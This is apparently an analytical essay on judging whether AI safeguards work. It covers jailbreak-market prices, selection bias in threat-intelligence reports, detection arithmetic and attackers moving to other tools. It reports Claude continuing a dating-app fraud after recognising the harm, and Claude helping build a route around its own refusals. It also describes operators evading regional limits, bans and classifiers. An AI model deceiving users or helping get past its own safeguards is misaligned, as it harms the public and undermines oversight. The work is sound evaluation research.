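The price rises to $80 whether safeguards improve, demand grows or honest sellers leave. An investigator can recognize growth in demand from the number of sales, which stays at 40 in that case and falls to 20 in the other two. To tell better safeguards from a shortage of sellers, the investigator also needs to know how much each seller supplies. If safeguards have improved, ten sellers supply two customers each. If five sellers have left, perhaps because the police arrested them, the other five still supply four each.

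In the last row, buyers know that half the sellers are cheats, so they will pay only half what working access is worth to them. The price falls to $30, although only half as many people get what they paid for. Someone who looked only at the price would conclude that the safeguards had weakened.

In *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005) distinguish the strength of a piece of software, which they measure by the expected cost of finding a flaw, from the risk of running it, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries. By the same distinction, if prices rise because more people want to misuse a model, its safeguards are as strong as before but the provider faces more risk.

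Other influences on price have little to do with safeguards. Poison Claude's operator can charge very little by relying on free credit, and Okta notes that resellers can earn extra money by selling their customers' prompts. Open-weight models also limit what people will pay, since few will buy an expensive jailbreak if a free model meets their needs. Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing a seller's price for ordinary access to a model with the same seller's price for supposedly unrestricted access to it. If both products work as described, the difference is roughly what buyers will pay to avoid refusals.

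### Sales, refunds and repeat buyers

A completed sale is better evidence than an advertised price because somebody has paid. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that belonged to WormGPT between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and valued them at $28,325.

That total appears to be wrong. It counts 0.241 bitcoin as $26,783 and 2.41 ether as $1,542, but a whole bitcoin cost less than $32,000 throughout the period. Those figures are close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in October 2023, so the researchers seem to have added the exchange rates instead of the value of the coins. At those rates, the coins were worth about $10,200, or $121 per payment, which is much closer to WormGPT's advertised fee of €109 a month.

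Even the corrected figure shows only that people paid. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT themselves and received nothing, and other buyers reported the same. The 84 payments may reflect a popular product, a successful fraud or some of each.

Refunds help to separate these possibilities only if sellers actually paid them. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that some resellers advertise money-back guarantees, but a dishonest seller can advertise one as easily as an honest seller. The outcome of an arbitration case is better evidence because it usually records what the buyer expected, what went wrong and whether the seller repaid them. If many customers demanded refunds in the two days after a provider updated its classifiers, the timing would be good evidence that the update had broken the product.

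Repeat purchases are the best of these records. If 100 people pay for a service in July and 60 of them pay again in August, most of them must have received something they valued, so the service is unlikely to be a pure fraud. Investigators seldom see such records unless somebody leaks a seller's database or the police seize it. Payment addresses are a weaker substitute, since one customer can use several and a seller can send money to their own.

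The missing customers may also be the most important ones. If Herley and Florêncio are right, buyers and sellers who trust each other will leave the open market. A fall in repeat purchases on a forum could mean that the product has stopped working, or that it works so well that its best customers now buy it privately. Even when customers keep paying, the investigator has to find out what they are buying. People may renew a subscription to Poison Claude for years because it is cheap, without ever getting past a refusal.

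## Reading threat-intelligence reports and missing cases

Once a provider has found a reseller's account, it can usually read in its logs what the reseller's customers ask for, while outsiders can only guess. Threat-intelligence reports publish a little of this information. They are among the best sources on what attackers do with a guarded model, but a poor guide to how often they do it, because most misuse never becomes a published case.

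### From misuse to a published case

After somebody misuses a model, the provider has to notice, perhaps because a classifier flags a request or another company sends a tip. An investigator then has to spend enough time on the account to work out what its owner was doing. Finally, the provider has to decide that the case is worth publishing and that the details won't help other attackers. The whole process reduces to a short formula:

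reported cases = operations × detection rate × publication rate

The detection rate is the share of operations that the provider notices, and the publication rate is the share of detected operations that it investigates and publishes.

Suppose attackers run 400 operations in a year. The provider detects half of them and publishes a tenth of what it detects, so readers see 400 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20 cases. The next year attackers run 600 operations but hide them better, and the provider detects only 30 per cent. Readers now see 600 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 18 cases. Published cases have fallen by a tenth while misuse has risen by half. Other changes could have produced the same 18 cases:

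| | Operations | Detection rate | Publication rate | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 50% | 10% | 20 |
| Second year: more misuse, better hidden | 600 | 30% | 10% | 18 |
| Second year: less misuse | 360 | 50% | 10% | 18 |
| Second year: a choosier publisher | 400 | 50% | 9% | 18 |

Better detection, by contrast, increases the number of cases a company finds. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand ransoms from possibly 17 or more organisations. In response, Anthropic began building a classifier to detect that kind of activity. If the classifier works, Anthropic will find more of these cases even if criminals don't attempt more.

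### Anthropic's two reports of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse in biology, work on conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model).

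Anthropic writes that the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to calculate what is common. For example, Anthropic reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes. But an attack run by AI agents is more novel than a request for help with a phishing email, so it was more likely to be included. The same caution applies to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Some small groups did run such campaigns, but readers can't tell from a selection of striking cases how many others tried and failed.

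One figure in the report is more useful for judging prevalence. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as good. Anthropic selected the activity by who the users were rather than by how alarming their requests looked, so the count includes harmless projects. It still misses any institution that hid its identity.

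The biology cases also show that the number of operations depends on what counts as misuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it banned the researchers in its two toxin cases for using Claude from countries it does not serve. One analyst could count these cases as possible weapons research and another as breaches of a regional restriction, so their totals would differ even with the same logs.

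Anthropic's other report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers many more cases. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. An account that Anthropic banned after two or three requests would probably have left too little detail to qualify, so the study may leave out many of the cases in which enforcement worked best.

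Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding separate scores for the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

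Riskier accounts made up 33.5% of the dataset in the first half of the study period and 56.1% in the second, a rise from about 0.50 to 1.28 for every low-risk account. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, changes in detection would have had to make riskier accounts about 2.5 times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones. That is a big change, but Anthropic announced its new classifier for AI-run data theft in August 2025, close to the middle of the study period. The risk score also draws on the company's safety classifiers, so changes to them could have affected the scores as well as which accounts were included.

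Guru and colleagues also point out that attackers' requests shifted from preparing attacks to working inside victims' networks. A classifier trained to catch people stealing data from live networks would produce the same shift, so this finding is less of an independent check than it seems.

Falling numbers are just as easy to misread. Phishing became 8.6 per cent less frequent in the second half. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary on the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that attackers have moved on to more significant uses of AI. But they may instead have started writing their phishing emails with a cheaper model. The firm itself warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

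### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can see

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the centre published seemed to be original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

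OpenAI could therefore see the operation's internal paperwork better than its output. This paperwork is valuable because outsiders almost never get to read it, but people writing to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their successes, so their claims need outside confirmation, as forum boasts do.

OpenAI's choice of subjects also affects which cases appear in its reports. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes romance scams as well as influence operations. The reports of June, August and October 2026 are each about covert influence. OpenAI may have just chosen a different subject for these later reports, so they don't show that scammers had left ChatGPT.

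A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who used several models. One Russian operation, for instance, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. In the dating-app fraud described in Anthropic's September report, Claude played the fake daters, another company's small model suggested replies for the human staff, and an image model made the profile pictures. If all the providers published what they saw, a careless reader could count this fraud three times.

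Cases are more likely to be counted twice when publishers use different names for the same operation. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had already described the method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Before adding up cases from different publishers, an investigator should compare the dates, victims, internet addresses and malware to see which reports concern the same operation.

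A provider's logs can include people who never chose its model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, in DeepSeek's case for selected users of coding tools. This complicates comparisons of safeguards, because someone who ran a replay test on DeepSeek through one of those tools in July 2026 may have been testing Claude.

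Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose latest edition appeared on 16 November, covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. The May edition drew on Gemini, the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, which helps organisations after a break-in. Incident responders can find an attack that used an open-weight model, which no provider's logs would contain. But they arrive after a victim notices something and calls for help, and they must infer the use of AI from what the attacker left behind. A set of instructions for AI agents on a compromised server is easy to recognise, but a phishing email may show no sign of which model wrote it, if any did.

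CyberInsider's article on the September edition describes an attacker who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. In November, Google again reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of agents. Because Google has different sources from Anthropic, its findings make it more likely that at least part of the rise in risk that Guru and colleagues measured is real. But they don't show whether anyone's safeguards failed, because that would require knowing which model the attackers used and what it refused.

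Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report compares each year with the previous one, and the latest edition covers July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026) introduced it on 1 October. The fixed periods make trends easier to follow than in reports published whenever a company has a case to describe, though changes in detection can still distort the comparison. Microsoft runs email, cloud and login systems that criminals attack constantly, so it can see a stolen account or a malicious message whichever model the attacker used. It usually can't see the attacker's conversation with another company's model. The report's AI chapter also covers attacks on AI systems, so anyone counting "AI threats" should separate those from attacks that use AI.

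### What one detected case shows about each layer

People cite the same published case as proof that safeguards fail and as proof that they work, and often both readings are right because they concern different layers. Somebody who used a provider's model for crime had got past at least one preventive layer, such as the sign-up check or refusal training. If the provider found the case itself, a monitoring layer had also worked, at least eventually.

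A biology case from Anthropic's September report gives mixed evidence about safeguards. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every other exchange associated with it. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated anyway and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform had got round the regional restriction by sending its traffic through the United States. It also used a service with zero data retention, which doesn't store the content of requests, and this limited what Anthropic could monitor.

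Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then helped edit the project's research outputs and wrote much of the code that sent sensitive prompts to more permissive models. This one case is good evidence that the classifier could block a clearly dangerous request and that a ban did not keep a determined operator out for long.

In another case, a researcher abroad sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic says that its classifiers forced the researcher to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models, and estimates that their help was mainly clerical. The safeguards on the stronger models succeeded, but the weaker models still answered the researcher for weeks before Anthropic discovered the work.

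Refusal training did much worse in the dating-app fraud. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 fake daters run by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic saw the scale of the fraud only when it looked across many accounts, which is a good argument for monitoring accounts as well as single messages.

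Some harmful-looking requests get through because the provider never meant to block them. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the toxin research pass because it targets known weapons that could cause catastrophes, not new compounds that might become medicines. Those cases are evidence that the safeguard's scope may be too narrow, not that someone jailbroke it.

How long a campaign runs before it is detected also matters. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the campaign quickly moved to a second pool. Monitoring identified the campaign but didn't prevent the operators from collecting a large amount of data.

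A provider may learn of a case from outside sources, so a published case doesn't always show that the provider's own monitoring worked. In 2025, Anthropic used public reporting, and then information that others shared privately, to find many accounts belonging to North Korean workers who were fraudulently holding remote jobs. An investigator should therefore record how the provider learned of each case, how long the activity lasted, what the safeguards blocked and whether the attacker came back.

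### Why almost no case involved Fable

Anthropic's September report states that only one of its misuse cases, which involved illicit distillation, used Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. Fable is the company's most capable generally available model, while access to the Mythos models is restricted. That restriction is probably enough to explain why Mythos is missing from most cases, so the absence of Fable is more interesting.

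The statement concerns only the cases in the report, so Anthropic could have found misuse of Fable and left it out. The chapter on cyber operations goes further and says that Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. It also mentions safeguards that greatly reduce the ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Yet the distillation chapter describes employees of the Chinese company Zhipu trying to extract Fable's cyber capabilities. This is presumably the exception, and Anthropic seems to have counted it as distillation rather than a cyber operation.

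Even without any selection by the publisher, a short silence would not mean much. If there are n operations and each has a probability q of being detected and reported, and they are independent, the chance that no report appears is

(1 − q)^n

With the first-year rates in the invented example, q is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If attackers had run 30 operations on Fable, the chance of seeing no report would be 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. With the second year's lower detection rate, q is 3 per cent and that chance rises to about 40 per cent. With q at 5 per cent, attackers would have to run 59 operations before the chance of seeing no report fell below one in 20.

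Operations aren't independent, and this usually makes a lack of reports even less informative, because attackers may share a method that hides all their operations. Let q be the chance of hearing about any one operation. Suppose there is an even chance that such a method exists and reduces q to zero, and that otherwise q is 10 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of hearing nothing about 30 operations is now 52 per cent.

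Strong safeguards are one explanation for Fable's absence, and the Zhipu case is the best evidence for it. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards degraded Zhipu's attempts until the company gave up, and its employees then chose less guarded models. This is much stronger evidence than Fable's absence alone, because Anthropic saw an attacker try, fail and stop. But Zhipu wanted large amounts of good training data, and a criminal who needs only one working exploit may keep trying for longer.

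Safeguards that stop many attackers should leave a record of blocked requests. The chikungunya investigation began with such a block. Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on Fable. If that includes failed attempts, hardly anyone tried, and the safeguards had little to stop unless their reputation had already deterred people. If it excludes failed attempts, the number of accounts Fable blocked would be far more informative than the absence of successful cases.

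Attackers also had little time to use Fable, which became available only towards the end of the period. The US government shut down access within days of the launch. If attackers had started ten operations a month on Fable over six weeks of access, they would have started 15. With q at 5 per cent, there is a 46 per cent chance that none of these would have appeared in the report, even if Fable's safeguards were no better than those of other models. Detection and investigation also take time. One hacktivist in the report ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, so somebody who began using Fable in August might not have been found before publication.

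Cost probably explains less. A more expensive model might deter people who pay for their own use, but several groups in the report used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who paid for that use.

It is harder to judge how much misuse of Fable went undetected. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for queries to Fable, which should make misuse harder to hide than on the zero-retention service that the virology platform used. But the firm also reports that Fable passes cybersecurity queries to a less capable model when its safeguards detect them. Depending on how Anthropic records these requests, an attacker who started with Fable could appear in the company's statistics as a user of another model.

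Finally, attackers may not have needed Fable. The groups in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to break into companies, steal government records and search for new software flaws. Someone whose tools already work with Opus has little reason to rebuild them around a new model with stricter safeguards. The safeguards would deserve some credit for discouraging attackers, but that wouldn't show that they could withstand a serious attack.

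Anthropic's statement is weak evidence that Fable's safeguards work, because the short period of availability alone could explain much of the absence of cases. The Zhipu case is moderately good evidence that the safeguards can make one kind of misuse too unrewarding to continue. An investigator citing the report should therefore use the Zhipu case rather than the absence of others.

### What publishers gain from their reports

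Security vendors earn money by selling protection against the threats they describe. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), whose description advertises both an account of attackers' shift to autonomous attacks and a Google product that uses Gemini to defend against them. In *Google*, a news article for The Hill, Mancini (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and that attackers' systems now find and exploit flaws "all without human involvement". This goes further than the assessment by Google's analysts, who put the threat at Stage 5. Mancini describes that stage as still involving at least one human operator.

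Providers also have commercial and political interests. Anthropic's distillation chapter accuses seven competing Chinese labs. Its biology chapter concludes that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, which supports the restrictions Anthropic has chosen. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with foreign propaganda, although the report calls the debate legitimate.

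A critic can add that the format makes the provider look good. Every case in Anthropic's September report ends with the company disrupting the activity. Anthropic can't publish operations it never noticed, and it has little reason to publicise any it noticed but failed to stop. Readers therefore see only successes and can't work out the failure rate.

Defenders of the reports can reply that the public would know much less without them, because providers hold the logs. The reports also include embarrassing admissions. Anthropic admits that the virology platform's operator returned within days, that Claude helped build a way around its own refusals, and that Claude kept deceiving users of the dating apps. A company that only wanted to look safe could have kept quiet. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no other private company had publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform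 for biological weapons.

Outsiders can check some of the details too. The September report lists internet domains and network addresses from several operations, which security firms can compare with their own records. CyberScoop notes that three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. This only partly supports Anthropic's account, because the agencies may have relied on information from the AI companies.

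On balance, these incentives are a better reason to doubt the conclusions than the specific observations. Anthropic would take a risk by inventing a domain name that anyone can look up, but it risks little by calling an operation unprecedented. Its report on GTG-20006, for example, says that AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it, which is an observation from the logs. Anthropic's conclusion that AI has shifted the burden of this contest onto defenders is an interpretation, and the company itself adds that attackers can outpace detection "at least in theory".

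Comparing providers by their number of published cases would strengthen the incentive to withhold them. A company with 20 published cases may have weaker safeguards than a company with none, or it may just search harder for misuse and publish more of what it finds. If journalists and regulators treat every case as a mark against the provider, companies can improve their record by publishing less, and misuse will appear to fall.

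## Checking whether attackers moved to other tools

Even a real drop in misuse of one model can mean only that attackers have moved to other tools. A fraudster who loses an account with one provider may be using a rival's chatbot within a day. The first provider then sees less misuse, but the fraudster's victims are no better off. To judge whether a safeguard protects the public as well as the provider, investigators have to check for this displacement by collecting evidence about tools the safeguard doesn't cover.

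### Where a blocked attacker can go

Attackers who can't get what they want from a model have at least five alternatives, and each leaves its traces in a different place:

| The attacker moves to | What still stands in the way | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider's model | That provider's safeguards | The other provider |
| An open-weight model | Hardware, skill and any refusals left in the model | Nobody, unless the attacker talks or leaves traces on a victim's network |
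| Stolen or resold access to the same model | Refusal training and classifiers | The provider, which may take the attacker for an ordinary customer |
| An older method without AI | The work that AI was saving | Victims and the police |
| The same model, with the task split into harmless-looking parts | Monitoring across many requests | The provider, if it looks beyond single messages |

Splitting a task is easy to overlook because classifiers flag fewer requests, even though the attacker is still doing the same work on the same model.

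There is direct evidence of most of these moves. Forum members turned to offline models when jailbreaks became scarce, Poison Claude's customers bought resold access, and several groups in Anthropic's reports used stolen keys. The virology platform that Anthropic investigated sent its sensitive prompts to more permissive models. These cases prove that some blocked misuse moves elsewhere, but they don't show how much.

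An attacker who gives up instead of switching tools has been deterred. A safeguard can even reduce misuse of tools it doesn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This could happen, for example, if attackers assume that other providers have become stricter too, or if a provider warns its competitors about a group it has banned.

When forum members discuss a model less, investigators need to judge separately whether the model has become harder to misuse and whether the public is safer. If members used to swap jailbreaks for the model and now say it isn't worth the trouble, the safeguard has probably made misuse harder. Whether the public is safer depends on what those members did next. It would be unfair to say a provider's safeguard failed because attackers left for a competitor without one, but the provider can't show from its own logs that it prevented any crime.

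Switching tools can also make an attacker harder to catch, since nobody can monitor or ban the user of an offline model. But attackers can switch only while another usable tool is available, so each provider that adopts a good safeguard makes the other providers' safeguards more valuable.

### What criminologists have found

Criminologists have studied the same problem in situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product to make a particular crime harder, for example with better locks or lighting. Critics often object that the crime will move elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26 per cent showed displacement and 27 per cent showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime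 also fell beyond the project's intended targets.

The 26 per cent is the share of observations that found any sign of displacement, however small, not the share of crime that moved. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the project's reduction in crime. The 574 observations are not independent, because each evaluation supplied between five and six on average.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, says the 102 came from a collection of more than 200. The rest included no check for displacement. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, a fairly weak standard, and the Center recommends using the figures only as a general guide. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering medium-sized and large areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

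These reviews give good reason not to assume that every blocked attacker will reappear elsewhere, but they can't tell us how often attackers switch AI tools. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets, while someone refused by one chatbot can paste the question into another within a minute. Running a large open-weight model is harder, so displacement may be high between commercial chatbots and lower from chatbots to offline models.

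Online crime is a closer comparison. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's server with traffic until it stops responding. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the FBI's seizure of 15 of them. One booter moved to a new address, which entered the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure.

But a service that returns quickly doesn't necessarily regain all its traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) tracked the effects of a later international operation for more than a year. The seized sites had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the first wave of seizures they drew about 2,500, and a year later almost none. Operators brought some of the booters back under new addresses, but by the end of the study all the addresses together drew only about 4,000 visits a day. The researchers suggest that some users hadn't noticed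 the new addresses announced in chat channels. A reseller who announces a comeback after a ban may likewise have lost most of their customers.

These figures count visits, not attacks, so they don't show how many victims the operation spared. A short-term rise in traffic can also be mistaken for growth in business. Right after the first wave of seizures, the number of visitors briefly rose by 50 per cent because users were going from one seized site to the next.

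### How to measure a move

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses a design that would also suit a study of an AI safeguard. MrDeepfakes, a site for sharing fake sexual images of real people, shut down on 5 May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. The researchers examined three other sites over 48 weeks to see whether activity there changed.

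The investigator first lists the likely substitutes, to avoid picking the ones that happened to grow, then counts activity on the original model and every substitute for several months before the safeguard changes. This baseline should end before attackers hear about the change. On one of the three sites, which the researchers call Website A, posting began to pull ahead in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have seen the law coming, or they may have been reacting to a British deadline that month.

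The investigator also needs to know when the safeguard changed. A provider may update a classifier without telling anyone, but regular replay tests can show roughly when it happened.

After the change, the investigator continues to count mentions and use of every substitute. Mentions are easier to find, but they may be questions, complaints or repeated news. Better evidence of use includes finished work that members post, resellers' sales, and tools that incident responders find on victims' networks. Counting people or operations is better than counting requests, because an attacker who moves to a weaker model may need several requests to do what one did before.

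Finally, a comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. If interest in AI is growing everywhere, substitutes will gain users even when nobody abandons the original model. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic control. For each fake-image section of a site, they combined the site's other pornographic sections, weighted so that the mixture closely tracked the fake-image section before the vote. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. A study of AI misuse might use forum talk about traditional malware as its comparison, but not if blocked attackers are likely to go back to it.

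All three sites gained activity. On average, Website A's section for fakes had 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, Website B's section for AI-generated images had 103 more, and a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan had 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86.1 per cent asked for fake sexual images of someone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved the activity to other platforms. They cite a similar result from Soska and Christin's 2015 study of dark-web marketplaces.

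But the gains are too large to have come only from former MrDeepfakes contributors. By the researchers' comparison figures, 1,880 people contributed 48,734 posts to MrDeepfakes over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A's weekly posts alone rose by more than five times that number. It also gained 111 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the vote, which is more than had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes. Some may have been MrDeepfakes visitors who had never posted there. Others were probably new to the activity, and the researchers report clear net growth. The study is therefore strong evidence that the closure and the new law didn't suppress fake images on these sites, but weaker evidence about how many people moved. To show movement, an investigator would need to link individuals across sites, for instance through reused names or posts explaining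 why they came.

### Calculating how much moved

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month to misuse model A. After a new safeguard, they make 40. Over the same period, attempts with substitutes rise from 60 to 105. Model A has lost 60 attempts and the substitutes have gained 45, so the displaced share is

45 / 60 = 75%

The other 15 attempts may have been deterred, or they may have moved to a tool that nobody was counting. If the list of substitutes is incomplete, the estimated share of displaced attempts is likely to be too low.

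This calculation assumes that nothing else changed. The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient to relax that assumption by using a comparison group. Adapted to AI, it is

WDQ = (S₁/C₁ − S₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

where A is the number of attempts on the guarded model, S the number with substitutes and C the activity in the comparison group. The subscript 0 means before the safeguard, and 1 means after it. When the safeguard has reduced attempts on A relative to the comparison group, the bottom line is negative. A quotient of −1 then means that substitutes gained as much as A lost. A value between −1 and 0 means that only part of the loss moved, and a value below −1 means that the substitutes gained more than A lost. A positive value suggests diffusion of benefits, because activity fell on the substitutes too.

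If the comparison group stays level, the quotient is −0.75, which matches the first calculation. But suppose activity in the comparison group grew from 200 to 240. Then

WDQ = (105/240 − 60/200) / (40/240 − 100/200) ≈ −0.41

With 20 per cent growth everywhere, model A would have had 120 attempts without the safeguard, so it lost 80. The substitutes would have had 72, so they gained 33. Only 41 per cent of the lost attempts moved to the substitutes, and the rest of the apparent displacement was ordinary growth.

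Even 75 per cent displacement can leave the public much safer if the substitutes are worse. Assume again that the comparison group stayed level. If half of all attempts with model A succeed, the original 100 attempts led to 50 successes. If 30 per cent succeed with substitutes, the expected number afterwards is

40 × 0.5 + 45 × 0.3 = 33.5

Expected successes have fallen by a third. The 60 attempts that already used substitutes are the same before and after, so they don't affect the difference.

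The result depends on which attackers stay with model A, and those who stay are probably more skilled than those who leave. If the 40 remaining attempts come from attackers who succeeded 70 per cent of the time both before and after the safeguard, they account for 28 successes, and the total after the safeguard is 28 + 13.5 = 41.5. The reduction is then 17 per cent, about half the earlier estimate, although the counts of attempts are the same. Investigators seldom know success rates this precisely, so they should report a range. They should also ask whether a success with a substitute does as much damage as a success with the original model.

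### Movement between image tools

Communities that make fake sexual images of real people are a useful second case because their members discuss tools openly. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread and 78,308 Reddit posts and comments from 9 June to 21 November 2025. In May 2025, Civitai, a large public library of image models, had removed models made to depict real people. Mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers describe as possible displacement.

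The timing is weak evidence because the data begin after Civitai's change, leaving no baseline, and the rise came about two months later. A single comment from July is more informative. The commenter explained that members had needed to make new models privately since the ban, but still couldn't find models of two particular celebrities. A chart of mentions would not have shown that this person had moved to another source and lost access to some models in the process.

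Switching to do-it-yourself tools takes skill, which some members teach. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who first took part in other ways and later posted their own images. Forty of them had previously interacted with someone who shared guides or answered technical questions. This suggests that teachers make switching easier, but the most active members may just talk to everyone, and the researchers don't report how many of the users who never made images had similar contact.

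On Reddit, promotion of one commercial app collapsed in October 2025 after the company changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Some users moved to alternatives. But many of the earlier posts came from people trying to earn credits by recruiting customers, so the drop in promotion doesn't show how many people stopped using the app.

The 4chan data end on 21 November because the community moved that day to another board, whose archives prohibit automated collection. A program that kept checking the old board would have recorded a sudden stop in activity. An investigator who sees this should read the last few threads, where members often say where they are going.

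Medeiros and colleagues also cite Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro for the claim that regulation only shifted users to other platforms. That citation shouldn't count as a second, independent finding of displacement.

### What attackers were using in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an account of attackers' tools on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks designed for security testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

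Attackers are therefore using two of the main substitutes for an ordinary account with a leading provider. This could be because safeguards pushed them away from the best-guarded models or because they chose the cheapest option. The NCSC doesn't establish which models they tried first, and an attacker who buys access from a reseller may still be using a guarded commercial model. Matching the attackers in these incidents to accounts that providers had blocked shortly beforehand would give better evidence of displacement.

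The finding about familiar weaknesses matters more for judging safeguards, because an attacker who only needs to scan many organisations quickly for known flaws may do almost as well with a mediocre model as with the best one. A safeguard on the best model would then prevent few of these attacks, even if nobody ever jailbroke that model.

The developer of an open-weight model can limit what attackers gain from it by changing the model before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how several models performed on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

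| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. An attacker who wanted the best available open model could use DeepSeek's instead and recover 4.7 of those points. The remaining reduction of 4.8 points is small compared with the jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

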